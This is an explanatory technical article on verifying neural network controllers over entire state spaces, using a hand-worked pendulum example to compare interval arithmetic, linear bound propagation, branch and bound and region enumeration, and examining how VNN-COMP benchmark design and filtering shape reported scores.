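# Benchmarks for Verifying Neural Network Controllers over an Entire State Space

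## What does it mean to verify a neural network controller over its whole state space?

A neural network controller is a neural network that reads the current state of a machine (position, speed, angles and so on) and outputs the next action, such as a torque or a steering angle. Engineers train these networks on examples or by trial and error, then test them in simulation, but the tests cover only the states they choose to try. Neural network verification tries to prove mathematically that a condition holds for every input in a specified set, or to find an input that violates it. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2019) traces the methods to reachability analysis, optimization and search.

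The size of the input set matters a great deal. Verifying an image classifier usually covers one photograph and its near-copies, whereas engineers often want to verify a controller over every state the machine might be in. A pendulum simple enough to work through by hand shows what this involves.

### A pendulum and its controller

Control engineers call the physical system the plant. The plant here is a ball on a massless rod, which a motor at the pivot has to keep upright. It comes from Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*. Its state is a pair $(\theta, \omega)$: the angle from upright, in radians, and the angular speed. With their values for mass, length, friction and gravity (0.5, 0.5, 0 and 1), the equation of motion is $\dot\omega = 2\sin\theta + 8T$, where $T$ is the torque. One time step of 0.05 then gives

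$$\theta' = \theta + 0.05\,\omega, \qquad \omega' = \omega + 0.1\sin\theta + 0.4\,T.$$

The torque changes the speed at once, but the angle only a step later.

The controller is a feedforward network, which is just a function. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, spell it out: each layer multiplies its input by a matrix, adds constants and applies a fixed nonlinear function. In a ReLU network that function is $\max(0, z)$. The pendulum's network takes two numbers and returns one. Real ones come out of training, but a hand-made one with two hidden neurons is easier to see through:

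$$\pi(\theta,\omega) = 1 - \max(0, v+1) + \max(0, v-1), \qquad v = \theta + 0.5\,\omega.$$

When $v$ lies between −1 and 1, the torque is $-v$, and outside that range it levels off at 1 or −1. The lines $v=-1$ and $v=1$ divide the state plane into three regions, and the network is linear on each. A trained ReLU network is also piecewise linear, but it usually has far too many pieces for anyone to work out its behaviour from the formula.

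Replacing $T$ with $\pi(x)$ connects the controller and plant in a closed loop, where each action changes the next state the controller receives. In *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) write the closed loop as a single map from state to next state, $g(x) = f(x, \pi(x))$. "Open loop" means the network alone.

### Queries and verdicts

A verification query has the form "for every input $x$ in the set $X$, the output satisfies $P$". *Scalable Synthesis of Formally Verified Neural Value Function for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) follows the usual practice of negating this statement and searching for an $x$ in $X$ whose output violates $P$. Checking infinitely many inputs one at a time is impossible, but the negation concerns a single input, which a list of constraints can describe. Some solvers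 can either find a solution to such a list or show that none exists. If a solver finds one, anybody can confirm the violation by running the network on that input.

The standard file formats follow the same pattern. As Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) explain in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, the network is stored in one file, in the ONNX format, and a separate VNN-LIB file lists constraints on its inputs and outputs. Suppose the pendulum's motor can take a torque of at most 1.5 in either direction. The constraints would then put the angle between −1 and 1, the speed between −4 and 4, and the torque above 1.5 or below −1.5. Because these constraints describe the bad case, the verifier's answers mean the opposite of what a newcomer expects. "Sat" (satisfiable) means that a counterexample exists, while "unsat" means that none exists, so the verifier has proved the property. "Unknown" means that the verifier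 reached no verdict.

A verifier is sound if it never proves a false property, and complete if it always reaches sat or unsat given enough time. Simple interval arithmetic is sound but not complete, as the hand-made controller shows. Over the rectangle just described, $v$ runs from −3 to 3, so the first hidden neuron outputs between 0 and 4 and the second between 0 and 2. Interval arithmetic treats these outputs as independent and bounds the torque between −3 and 3. This bound is correct but too loose to prove a limit of 1.5, so the method returns unknown even though the real torque never passes 1.

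If the rectangle is divided into 128 equal boxes, 8 along the angle and 16 along the speed, the same arithmetic shows that the torque stays within the limit in every box. This method, called branch and bound, splits a problem until easily computed bounds are enough to settle each part. α,β-CROWN, the verifier that Li and colleagues describe, typically works in a similar order on control problems. It searches for a counterexample, tries one pass of much better bounds, and then splits the problem until it reaches a verdict or runs out of time.

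Even a correct proof can fail to hold for the deployed network, because that network rounds its calculations, while solvers often treat it as if it computed with exact real numbers, as Roy and colleagues point out. Rounding hardly matters for a torque limit that is met by a wide margin, but it might for a property that only barely holds.

### A small ball and the whole rectangle

Suppose a trained network replaces the hand-made one, and a test log contains the state (0.30, −0.50). An engineer can ask whether the torque stays within its limit near that state or over the whole state space.

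| | Local query | Whole-state-space query |
|---|---|---|
| Set $X$ | angle 0.29 to 0.31, speed −0.51 to −0.49 | angle −1 to 1, speed −4 to 4 |
| Condition $P$ | torque between −1.5 and 1.5 | torque between −1.5 and 1.5 |
| Unsat | The limit holds at every state within 0.01 of the recorded one, in each coordinate | The limit holds at every state in the rectangle, recorded or not |
| Sat | A state very close to the recorded one breaks the limit | Some state in the rectangle breaks the limit, possibly one the pendulum never reaches |
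| Unknown | No conclusion | No conclusion |

The small set is called a perturbation ball, and a property over it is called a local property. The ball is a square because the distance limit applies to each coordinate separately. The rectangle has 40,000 times the ball's area. Unlike a proof over one ball, which applies only there, a proof over the rectangle applies to every ball inside it.

Sampling a million states proves neither property. In a 1,000 by 1,000 grid over the rectangle, neighbouring angles are about 0.002 apart. Three extra ReLU neurons can add a ridge to the network that is zero everywhere except on a strip of angles 0.001 wide, where it peaks at a torque of 3. If the strip lies between two columns of the grid, every sample passes even though the controller is broken. Random samples would land on that ridge, but if the bad states fill only a ten-millionth of the rectangle,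 a million random draws miss them all about nine times in ten. Packing the samples into the small ball shrinks the gaps but doesn't close them. A guaranteed limit on how fast the output can change between samples would close them, but the proof would then depend on that limit and not on sampling alone.

One might suspect that such pockets only turn up in contrived examples. An experiment by Yang and colleagues suggests otherwise. They trained networks for nine control tasks and hunted for violating states 1,000 at a time, following gradients, which is a good deal stronger than blind sampling. They called an exact verifier only once the hunt had stopped turning anything up. In four of the nine tasks, violations still remained. For a robot arm with a six-dimensional state, verification failed 14 times before the 15th attempt gave a proof. (Their pendulum passed first time.)

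### Who decides what "entire" means

"Entire state space" always means a bounded region that someone fixed beforehand. Angular speed, for example, has no natural maximum, so someone had to choose 4 as the rectangle's edge. The person who proposes a benchmark chooses its region, but in practice the engineer who will rely on the proof should choose it. The region is usually a box, partly because of what the tools accept. Li and colleagues note that α,β-CROWN accepts only box-shaped input sets, so they begin by fixing a box around the target state.

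If the box is too small, the proof omits states that the pendulum will reach after a hard shove. If it is too large, it includes states from which no motor of this strength could keep the pendulum from falling, so a safety property fails whatever the network does. The pendulum can also leave the box. From an angle of 1 and a speed of 4, the next angle is 1.2 whatever the torque, which is outside the box, where the proof no longer applies.

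### One step at every state, or a trajectory over time

A network that always outputs zero torque satisfies both queries in the table but lets the pendulum fall over. Teuber and colleagues argue that open-loop analysis alone cannot justify the safety of a controlled system, because it leaves out the feedback through the plant. A condition about whether the pendulum falls has to include the plant's dynamics.

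One way is to state a condition on trajectories. Sasaki and colleagues require a pendulum's angle to stay between 0 and 1 from 0.5 to 1 second after the start, for every starting angle between 1.0 and 1.175 and every starting speed between 0 and 0.2. Tools check this by enclosing the reachable set, which is all the states the control loop can occupy at each moment. The guarantee ends at one second, but the safety of adaptive cruise control, an example from Teuber and colleagues, should not depend on the length of the trip.

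The alternative is to impose a condition on a single control step from every state in a set $S$ inside the rectangle. Each state in $S$ must have an acceptable angle, and the next state must also be in $S$. The second requirement is forward invariance. Together, they guarantee safety for unlimited time by induction. If the pendulum starts in $S$, each step keeps it in $S$, so its angle is acceptable at every step.

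The rectangle itself cannot serve as $S$, because the pendulum leaves it from that corner under any controller. A slanted piece of it works: all states where both $\theta$ and $v = \theta + 0.5\,\omega$ lie between −1 and 1. A little algebra turns one step of the plant into

$$\theta' = 0.9\,\theta + 0.1\,v, \qquad v' = 1.1\,v - 0.1\,\theta + 0.05\sin\theta + 0.2\,T.$$

The new angle is a weighted average of two numbers between −1 and 1, so it stays in that range for any torque. The value of $v'$ depends on the controller. The hand-made controller outputs $T = -v$ on this set, so $v' = 0.9\,v - 0.1\,\theta + 0.05\sin\theta$, which never exceeds 0.96 in absolute value. In this step-by-step model, this controller therefore keeps the pendulum within one radian of upright forever from any start in $S$. With zero torque, the pendulum can leave $S$. For example, at an angle of −1 and a speed of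 4, $v'$ is about 1.16.

For a trained network the query becomes "for every state in the rectangle, if it lies in $S$, then $v'$ lies between −1 and 1". The network enters only through $T$, and the plant's equation is written into the condition, so the query is about the network alone. Teuber and colleagues apply the same idea to harder systems. They start from a proof that establishes, without any network, which actions are safe in each state of an invariant set. Then they verify that the network always picks one of those actions, so the proof's guarantee for unlimited time also holds for the system under the network's control.

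However, someone has to supply the set $S$. For more complicated systems, researchers often train a second network, called a safety certificate, and the sign of its output shows whether a state is in $S$. Lyapunov functions play a similar role in proofs that the system settles at its target.

A failed one-step check is also less conclusive than a successful one. A sat answer shows only that this particular $S$ does not work. The controller may still be safe, and another $S$ might prove it. Yang and colleagues state the two requirements as both necessary and sufficient for a set of safe starting states, but necessity seems too strong under their definition. For example, a single state from which the pendulum moves elsewhere and stays safe is a set of safe starting states, but it is not invariant.

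### Instances, benchmarks and the two competitions

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) has compared verifiers every year since 2020, using standard file formats and hardware of equal cost. Most of the properties that the verifiers check are open-loop.

ARCH-COMP AINNCS, a friendly competition for systems with neural network controllers, covers closed-loop behaviour over time. The 2026 edition included four tools and 12 problems, and the organisers chose not to publish a ranking.

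*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) defines an instance as one network, one property and one time limit, and a benchmark as a set of related instances. The time limits in a benchmark may total at most six hours, so in a benchmark of 100 instances they can average at most 3.6 minutes.

The ball and rectangle queries in the pendulum table would both make valid instances, and their files would differ only in the four bounds on angle and speed. What a competition measures therefore depends on the bounds that benchmark proposers choose. The proposers of cersyve, a VNN-COMP benchmark of control tasks, chose the whole state space because, they say, most existing benchmarks cover only small sets around data points or part of the state space.

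## Why is a whole state space harder to verify than a small perturbation ball?

A verifier bounds a network's output over a whole set of inputs, and these bounds usually get looser as the set gets wider. In a ReLU network, the looseness comes from unstable neurons, which are neurons whose input $z$ to $\max(0,z)$ takes both signs over the set. The verifier has to approximate these neurons. If $z$ keeps one sign over the whole set, the neuron is stable, and the verifier can treat it exactly because it is linear there.

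In the hand-made pendulum controller, $v$ stays between 0.035 and 0.065 within 0.01 of the recorded state (0.30, −0.50), so one hidden neuron is always on, the other is always off, and the torque is exactly $-v$. Over the whole rectangle, $v$ runs from −3 to 3, and each neuron is on in some states and off in others. Trained networks have many more neurons but tend to behave the same way. In a small ball, most neurons stay on or stay off, so the network is nearly linear, while across a whole domain most of them switch.

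### Bounds from intervals and bounds from lines

Interval arithmetic can fail to prove a true property even for a network with a single input. Take $f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, which equals $|x|$, and the property that $f(x)$ is at most 1.1 for every $x$ between −1 and 1. The property is true. Interval arithmetic pushes the range of $x$ forward through the network. The two neurons receive $x$ and $-x$, which both range from −1 to 1, so each neuron outputs values between 0 and 1. Interval arithmetic treats the two outputs as independent, so its upper bound on their sum is 2, although a true output of 2 would need $x$ to be 1 and −1 at the same time.

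Splitting the range at 0 proves the property. Between 0 and 1 the second neuron outputs 0, so the bound on the sum is 1. The same bound holds between −1 and 0, where the first neuron outputs 0. A ball of radius 0.1 around 0.5 needs no split, because $x$ stays between 0.4 and 0.6. The second neuron outputs 0 throughout that range, and the bound is 0.6, which is exact.

α,β-CROWN uses a better method, linear bound propagation, which keeps its bounds as functions of the input. For an unstable neuron whose $z$ lies between $l$ and $u$, Li and colleagues use two straight lines:

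$$\alpha z \;\le\; \max(0,z) \;\le\; \frac{u\,(z-l)}{u-l}, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1.$$

The upper line joins the two ends of the neuron's graph, and the verifier can choose the slope $\alpha$ of the lower line. To bound the output from above, the verifier works backwards from the output. It replaces each neuron with its upper line if the neuron's coefficient is positive and with its lower line if the coefficient is negative, then substitutes the previous layer's formula, repeating until only the network's inputs remain. The result is a linear function that lies above the output everywhere in the box. Its largest value is at a corner, which is easy to find. The verifier needs $l$ and $u$ for every neuron beforehand, and it can get them by running the same procedure on the part of the network that leads up to that neuron. One backward pass takes about as much computation as a gradient.

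On the $|x|$ network, the upper lines give

$$f(x) \;\le\; \tfrac12(x+1) + \tfrac12(-x+1) \;=\; 1.$$

The two $x$ terms cancel because the method remembers that they are the same $x$, so it proves the property without a split.

Linear bounds can still be too loose to verify a property over a wide set of inputs. For a ReLU whose input $z$ lies between $l < 0$ and $u > 0$, the upper line is too high by $-ul/(u-l)$ at $z=0$. If the range is $-r$ to $r$, this error is $r/2$, so it grows in proportion to the width of the range. The errors also build up in a deep network, because loose bounds on one layer widen the ranges in the next. Some neurons there are then treated as unstable, although they never switch between active and inactive. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) describes how such loose bounds on the hidden layers lead to deeper splitting and longer runs.

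The pendulum controller is small enough to show a failure. Over the whole rectangle, linear bound propagation gives

$$T \;\le\; 1 - \alpha(v+1) + \tfrac13(v+3).$$

The best choice is $\alpha = 1/3$, which cancels the $v$ terms and gives a bound of 5/3, or about 1.67. This is much tighter than the bound of 3 from interval arithmetic, but it is still above the motor's limit of 1.5, so it doesn't settle whether the torque stays within the limit. Splitting the rectangle at zero speed does. In the upper half, $v$ runs from −1 to 3, the first neuron never switches, and the bounds on the torque tighten to exactly −1 and 1. By symmetry, the same bounds hold in the lower half. The proof therefore needs only two boxes, compared with 128 for interval arithmetic.

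### Splitting the inputs

Branch and bound automates such cuts. Suppose the property has the form $F(x) > 0$, where $F$ is the margin by which a state satisfies it. The version in the tutorial by Li and colleagues runs as follows:

1. Put the whole domain, as one box, on a list of unproved boxes.
2. Take a batch of boxes off the list and compute a lower bound on $F$ over each of them.
3. Discard every box whose lower bound is positive, because the property holds throughout it.
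4. Cut each remaining box in two and put both halves back on the list.
5. Repeat until the list is empty, which proves the property, or until time runs out.

α,β-CROWN also hunts for counterexamples inside the smaller boxes along the way. A graphics processor (GPU) can bound tens of thousands of boxes at the same time, and much of the method's speed comes from this.

Where the verifier cuts a box can matter a great deal. Li and colleagues describe two common rules. Naive branching halves the longest edge. Smart branching cuts the axis along which the verifier's just-computed linear lower bound $\underline{a}^\top x + \underline{b}$ varies most, which is the axis $i$ with the largest value of $|\underline{a}_i|\,(u_i - l_i)$. On the pendulum's rectangle the speed range is four times as wide as the angle range, so smart branching cuts the angle only if the bound is more than four times as sensitive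 to angle as to speed. Naive branching takes little compute but ignores how the network depends on each input, as *Closing the Loop* (2026) points out. It also depends on the choice of units. With angles in degrees and speeds still in radians per second, the pendulum's longest edge would be the angle. Li and colleagues often prefer smart branching, though they say it does not always help.

Besides covering a wider region, a proof over a whole state space has to hold where the margin is smallest. In a stability proof, that always includes the area around the target state. A Lyapunov function is zero at the target, positive elsewhere and decreasing along every trajectory. Because it cannot decrease further at the target, the margin shrinks to zero as states approach it, and bounds that are tight enough elsewhere become too loose. In *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*,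 Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024) therefore changed α,β-CROWN's splitting rule to encourage cuts at the target. A small perturbation ball away from the target avoids this problem.

The number of boxes can grow exponentially with the number of state variables. Dividing each axis into ten pieces gives 100 boxes for a pendulum with two state variables, a million for a system with six, and a trillion for one with twelve, such as a drone that can move and turn freely in three dimensions. Branch and bound cuts finely only where the bounds are loose, so it usually needs far fewer boxes than an equally fine even grid, but the number can still become too large as state variables are added. In one of the longest runs that Zhou and colleagues report, α,β-CROWN worked through 1.1 billion subproblems in 22 hours, or about 14,000 a second. At that rate, a million boxes would take just over a minute and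 a trillion would take more than two years.

### Splitting the neurons

A verifier can also split on a neuron instead of an input. It picks an unstable neuron and considers two cases, $z \ge 0$ and $z \le 0$, in each of which the neuron is linear. Once every neuron has a fixed case, the whole network is a single affine map (a linear function plus a constant) and is easy to check. However, $N$ neurons allow up to $2^N$ combinations of cases. *Learning to Split* (2025) explains that verifiers reduce this number by using bounds to find neurons that are stable in the current subproblem and so need no split.

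The number that matters is therefore $U$, the count of unstable neurons, and Zhou and colleagues put the worst case at about $2^U$ subproblems. Ten fewer unstable neurons make the worst case about a thousand times smaller. This is one more reason why small balls are easier. A network with 300 neurons might have 20 unstable ones in a ball and 250 over a whole domain. (These two numbers are only for illustration.)

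Verifying an image classifier usually requires splitting on neurons rather than inputs. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs, and cutting the range of each one in two would produce 2^3,072 boxes, a number with 925 digits. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) calls input splitting intractable for such data and says that splitting on ReLU neurons scales better. Many of those neurons are also stable in a small ball around an image, so they don't need to be split.

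For a controller with few inputs and wide ranges, splitting the input box works better than splitting on neurons. Cutting the box narrows the range of every neuron, so a single cut can stabilise many of them. Splitting on a neuron may not tighten the bounds on earlier layers, according to *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019), which found input splits highly effective on small problems with few inputs. Input splits also work with any activation function. Neuron splits can guarantee a verdict only when the function is piecewise linear, as *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (2023) notes, which rules out smooth functions such as tanh. Closed-loop properties also involve the plant's sines and products, which cannot be divided into a finite number of exactly linear cases.

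Tools in the 2025 edition of VNN-COMP roughly followed this division. According to the tool descriptions collected in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), PyRAT, a verifier from the French research agency CEA, split inputs on smaller problems and ReLU neurons on larger networks. CORA, from the Technical University of Munich, split both at once. Another approach is to train networks to be easier to verify.

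### Discarding what is already proved

When plain branch and bound cannot prove the property on a whole box, it cuts the box in two and starts again on both halves. This repeats some work if the linear bound had already proved the property on most of the box. Zhou and colleagues first use that bound to trim proved regions from the box, which they call clipping.

For the pendulum, setting $\alpha = 1$ gives an upper bound on the torque of $1 - \tfrac23 v$ over the whole rectangle. This bound reaches 3, which is above the torque limit of 1.5, but it is below 1.5 wherever $v$ is greater than −0.75, so the upper limit is proved there. Only states with $v \le -0.75$ remain. Since the angle is at least −1, these states all have a speed of 0.5 or less, and the verifier can trim the speed range from [−4, 4] to [−4, 0.5]. On the trimmed box $v$ is at most 1.25, and a second pass bounds the torque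 by 1.25. This proves the upper limit without any split, and the lower limit follows by symmetry.

Relaxed clipping shrinks the box, so the bounds on every neuron are computed over a smaller range. Complete clipping uses the slanted cut directly to tighten the bounds on individual neurons, which is more precise but takes longer per subproblem.

Zhou and colleagues tested relaxed and complete clipping on lsnc, a VNN-COMP benchmark of Lyapunov conditions for neural controllers. Without clipping, α,β-CROWN needed 142.3 million subproblems to verify 40 instances. Relaxed clipping reduced this to 92.4 million, and complete clipping reduced it by 96%, to 5.3 million. Running time fell much less, from 115 seconds to 84, because each subproblem took longer. All three versions verified the same 40 instances. In the 2025 competition report, the α,β-CROWN team says clipping reduces both problem size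 and running time by over 50% on Lyapunov problems. The reduction in time on lsnc was about half that, though the team may have been referring to other Lyapunov problems. On nn4sys, a benchmark of networks for computer systems, complete clipping halved the number of subproblems but nearly doubled the running time.

Clipping made a bigger difference on harder problems. Zhou and colleagues tested three stability tasks, one with a cart balancing a pole and two with a quadrotor flying in a vertical plane, and allowed three days for each. α,β-CROWN without clipping finished none of them. Relaxed clipping took 58 hours on the smaller quadrotor task, and complete clipping took 22. Only complete clipping finished the larger one, in 29 hours. VNN-COMP allows six hours for a whole benchmark, so none of these quadrotor proofs would have finished in time.

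### Checking every linear region

A verifier can avoid looser bounds and more cuts by listing the regions where the ReLU network is affine and handling them one at a time. The $|x|$ network has two such regions, each with a constant slope.

For the one-variable system $\dot x = -\sin x$, with $x$ between −1 and 1, a network that computes $|x|$ is a Lyapunov function. It is zero at the target $x=0$ and positive elsewhere. To the right of 0 its slope is 1, so it changes at the rate $-\sin x$, which is negative there. To the left its slope is −1, so it changes at the rate $\sin x$, which is also negative there. The network is linear on each side of 0, so all the nonlinearity within each region comes from the plant.

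Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperlyve*, turn this into a tool for deep networks. Hyperlyve trains a ReLU network $V$ as a candidate Lyapunov function, lists all of its regions in the chosen domain, and checks each region. If some regions fail, it adds the failing states to the training data and tries again. It does not list the regions of the controller, which counts as part of the plant. (The controllers in the experiments use tanh, so they have no linear regions to list.)

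Each region is a polytope, a shape with flat faces, and a neuron of $V$ switches at each face inside the domain. To list the regions, Hyperlyve starts in one, finds its faces, and crosses each face by flipping every neuron that switches there. It then checks that the new region has some volume by finding the largest ball that fits inside, and records the pattern of active neurons so that it doesn't visit the region twice. When no unvisited neighbours remain, it has found every region. For a deep network, it does this layer by layer. The first layer divides the domain into regions, and the second subdivides each of those separately, so different processor cores can work on different regions without coordinating.

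A Lyapunov function is zero at the target and positive around it, so if it is piecewise linear, it must have a corner there, as $|x|$ does at 0. Many neurons therefore usually switch at exactly the same point. This causes difficulty because many tools for listing regions assume that it never happens.

Each region then has to pass two checks. The first is that $V$ is positive, which only requires evaluating $V$ at the region's corners, because $V$ is linear there and its smallest value is at a corner. The second is the decrease condition, that $\nabla V \cdot f(x)$ is negative, where $\nabla V$ is constant on the region and $f$ is the closed loop's equation of motion. Since $f$ is usually nonlinear, Hyperlyve still needs linear bounds and branch and bound for this check, but only for $f$ and only on one small region at a time.

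### How hard the problem is in theory

Yarbrough and colleagues also proved that both checks are co-NP-complete. A counterexample is easy to confirm, but no known method can always prove in reasonable time that there is none, and most computer scientists believe no such method exists. Counting a network's regions is at least as hard, since it is #P-complete even with one hidden layer.

The two checks are hard for different reasons. The positivity check is easy once the corners of all the regions are known, so its difficulty lies in finding the regions. The proof for the decrease condition uses a single region with quadratic dynamics, so the plant alone can make that check hard even when the regions are known.

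Worst cases are a poor guide to typical networks, however. One of the ACAS Xu networks, which advise aircraft on how to avoid collisions, has 300 neurons and so up to $2^{300}$ combinations of active neurons, a number with 91 digits. But Hyperlyve found only 39,835 regions in the network's domain.

### What Hyperlyve achieved

Yarbrough and colleagues first compared the listing step with two other tools that return exact regions, RPM and Relucent, using a 64-core processor and a one-hour limit. The table gives some of the times in seconds.

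| Network | Inputs | Regions | RPM | Relucent | Hyperlyve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lyapunov function for an epidemic | 6 | 284 | wrong result | 3.0 | 4.6 |
| Lunar-lander game controller | 8 | 734 | 3.8 | 36.5 | 4.6 |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 39,835 | 350.2 | 1,212.3 | 8.0 |
| TaxiNet (aircraft taxiing) | 2 | 280,217 | over 1 hour | over 1 hour | 77.6 |
| Rejoin (aircraft formation) | 8 | 6,370,164 | over 1 hour | over 1 hour | 940.2 |

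In these results, only the comparison with Relucent on ACAS Xu matches the abstract's claim of being over 150 times faster than competing tools. On the same network, the new tool is 44 times faster than RPM. It is clearly faster on large networks, but one of the older tools was slightly faster on the smallest ones. The number of inputs also poorly predicts the number of regions, since two networks in the table with eight inputs each differ in region count by a factor of more than 8,000.

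A second set of experiments compared Hyperlyve's per-region checks with verifying $V$ over the whole domain at once. The whole-domain verifiers were α,β-CROWN with complete clipping and Vibecheck, which came first and second in VNN-COMP 2026. All three tools received the same valid Lyapunov functions, so the correct result was always a proof. Hyperlyve ran without a GPU, and the table again gives times in seconds.

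| System | State variables | Neural controller | α,β-CROWN | Vibecheck | Hyperlyve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 2 | yes | 14.7 | 6.9 | 6.5 |
| Lorenz system | 3 | no | 32.7 | 8.4 | 11.7 |
| Two-link robot arm | 4 | yes | over 1 hour | over 1 hour | 143.2 |
| Epidemic in 5 places | 5 | no | 139.7 | over 1 hour | 3.2 |
| Epidemic in 7 to 10 places | 7–10 | no | over 1 hour | over 1 hour | 3.2–3.3 |

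With invalid candidates, the gap between the tools depended on how wrong the candidate was. Early in training, all three tools found a first counterexample in about two seconds. Late in training, when the robot arm's candidate failed in only one region, Hyperlyve found the fault in 13 seconds, α,β-CROWN took 53 minutes and Vibecheck ran out of time. A small pocket of bad states in a large domain is also hard to find by random sampling.

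The comparison may not show α,β-CROWN at its best. Yarbrough and colleagues report using "naive branching" because it outperformed input splitting, which is puzzling because Li and colleagues use that name for a kind of input splitting. The candidates also suit Hyperlyve, since they are small ReLU networks, with at most 48 hidden neurons each, produced by Hyperlyve's own training loop. α,β-CROWN also handles smooth Lyapunov functions, which have no linear regions to list.

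Yarbrough and colleagues also timed training and proof together for Hyperlyve and three other methods. On the pendulum, Hyperlyve took 11 seconds. FOSSIL and LyZNet, which rely on a general-purpose solver, took 703 and 318 seconds, and a two-stage method built on α,β-CROWN took 595 seconds, including its preparation. On the epidemic models, FOSSIL was faster with three or four state variables but timed out with eight or more. The network sizes differed across methods, so these times are only a rough guide.

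Hyperlyve reached ten dimensions on a model of an epidemic in ten connected places, which has no neural controller. Infection levels cannot be negative, so the target, a state with no disease, sits at a corner of the domain. There a weighted sum of the infection levels can serve as a Lyapunov function if small outbreaks die out fast enough, so $V$ doesn't really need to be complicated. The largest system with a neural controller was the robot arm, with four state variables. Its domain allowed each joint only 22.5 degrees of movement either way, and training and proof together took 53 minutes of the one hour allowed.

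The proofs also don't cover a small region around the target. The margin shrinks to zero at the target and computers round their calculations, so Hyperlyve excludes all states within a millionth of the target in every coordinate. The excluded radius is about a ten-thousandth for FOSSIL, a hundredth for LyZNet and, after rescaling, a tenth for the two-stage method.

Yarbrough and colleagues describe their result as stability throughout the domain, and they contrast it with methods that certify only a smaller region from which every trajectory reaches the target. This seems too generous. If $V$ decreases everywhere in a box, a trajectory converges as long as it stays in the box, but it may leave. Yang, Dai and colleagues make this point about earlier methods: states in the box but outside the invariant set have no guarantee of convergence. One of Hyperlyve's own test systems illustrates it.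 Its first state variable follows $\dot x_1 = -x_1 + x_1 x_2$, and the larger of its two domains extends to 100 in $x_1$ and 10 in $x_2$. At that corner $x_1$ grows at a rate of 900, so the trajectory leaves the domain at once and the proof no longer applies to it. (It does come back eventually. Ahmadi, Krstic and Parrilo, who devised the system, proved in 2011 that it converges from every starting state.)

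## What do image-classification benchmarks measure, and what do they leave out?

Nine of the 24 benchmarks in the regular track of VNN-COMP 2026 test whether an image classifier gives the same answer when an image changes slightly. By Ladner and colleagues' count, these nine contain 1,075 of the track's 3,373 instances, while the two benchmarks built on certificates for controllers, cersyve and LSNC-ReLU, contain 92. The final scores are less skewed toward image classification because every benchmark has the same weight, whatever its size.

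Three of the nine image benchmarks have 200 instances each: CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and a set of vision transformers. All three come from the team behind α,β-CROWN.

### How a photograph becomes an instance

A CIFAR-100 instance starts from a test photograph that the network classifies correctly. The photograph has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, so the input is a list $x_0$ of 3,072 numbers, here scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The input set contains every image in which no number differs from the original by more than 1/255, which is one step on the brightness scale of an ordinary image file. The property is that the label stays the same:

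$$f_y(x) > f_j(x) \quad \text{for every class } j \ne y, \text{ whenever } \|x - x_0\|_\infty \le \tfrac{1}{255}.$$

Here $f_j(x)$ is the network's score for class $j$, $y$ is the correct class, and the norm is the largest change in any coordinate. A proof has to rule out all 99 wrong classes.

TinyImageNet instances work the same way but have 200 classes and larger photographs. (The benchmark's description gives 64 by 64 pixels, but the competition's overview lists 9,408 inputs, which would fit a crop of 56 by 56.) Both sets use residual networks, which are convolutional networks with shortcuts between layers. The third set uses vision transformers to sort CIFAR-10 photographs into ten classes, again with a radius of 1/255. Vision transformers cut a picture into patches and combine information across them with an operation called attention. Since transformers are hard to verify, the proposers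 kept them to two or three layers. Every instance in the three sets has a time limit of 100 seconds.

*The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (Müller, Brix and colleagues, 2022) reports that the proposers of the residual networks also chose the training method with the competition in mind. Networks trained purely to be provable were inaccurate and so easy that interval arithmetic could verify them, while those trained purely to resist attacks were impossible to verify. The proposers therefore mixed the two kinds of training, which gave networks of medium difficulty.

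### What filtering does to the scores

For CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, the proposers then removed every photograph that plain CROWN could verify. Plain CROWN is the basic form of linear bound propagation, with no splitting and no tuning of the slopes. In 2022 they also removed every photograph for which a standard attack, which repeatedly nudges the image in the direction that most weakens the correct label, found a counterexample. The current sets keep some of these, about 18%, to catch verifiers that "prove" false properties. For the vision transformers, the proposers removed photographs that a CROWN-like method verified easily and those for which the attack found a counterexample.

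Earlier benchmark sets were closer to an unfiltered sample of test images. One CIFAR-10 set in *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* (Bak, Liu and Johnson, 2021) used the first 100 test images, excluding only those that the network misclassified, and perturbation radii of 2/255 and 8/255.

The filter has a large effect on CIFAR-100, which can be roughly estimated from the accuracies that Müller and colleagues report. The smaller of the two current networks classifies 54.6% of the test photographs correctly. The attack succeeds on 14.2% of all photographs and CROWN proves 29.1%, which leaves 11.3% correctly classified but undecided. On an unfiltered sample of correctly classified photographs, an attack followed by plain CROWN would therefore settle about 79%.

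In 2026, α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 33 of the 200 CIFAR-100 instances and proved 127 of the other 167, or about three-quarters. If it did equally well on this network's undecided photographs, it would settle about 95% of the unfiltered sample, some 16 percentage points more than the simple method. On the filtered set, α,β-CROWN settled 80% of instances, while SuperSimple, a baseline that runs an attack and then bound propagation without splitting, settled 16.5%.

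SuperSimple proved nothing on CIFAR-100 or TinyImageNet. The filter probably isn't the whole reason, because SuperSimple also tries optimised slopes, which are tighter than plain CROWN, and it ran without a GPU. Plain CROWN itself, however, would score zero because of how the instances were chosen. Shi, Jin and colleagues (2024) note the same effect in *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities*, where plain CROWN could verify none of the CIFAR-10 instances because they had kept only relatively hard ones.

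Filtering makes sense for a competition, because instances that every tool solves don't help distinguish the tools. But after filtering, a score of 80% is weak evidence of how often a network is robust or how often a verifier would succeed on a new photograph.

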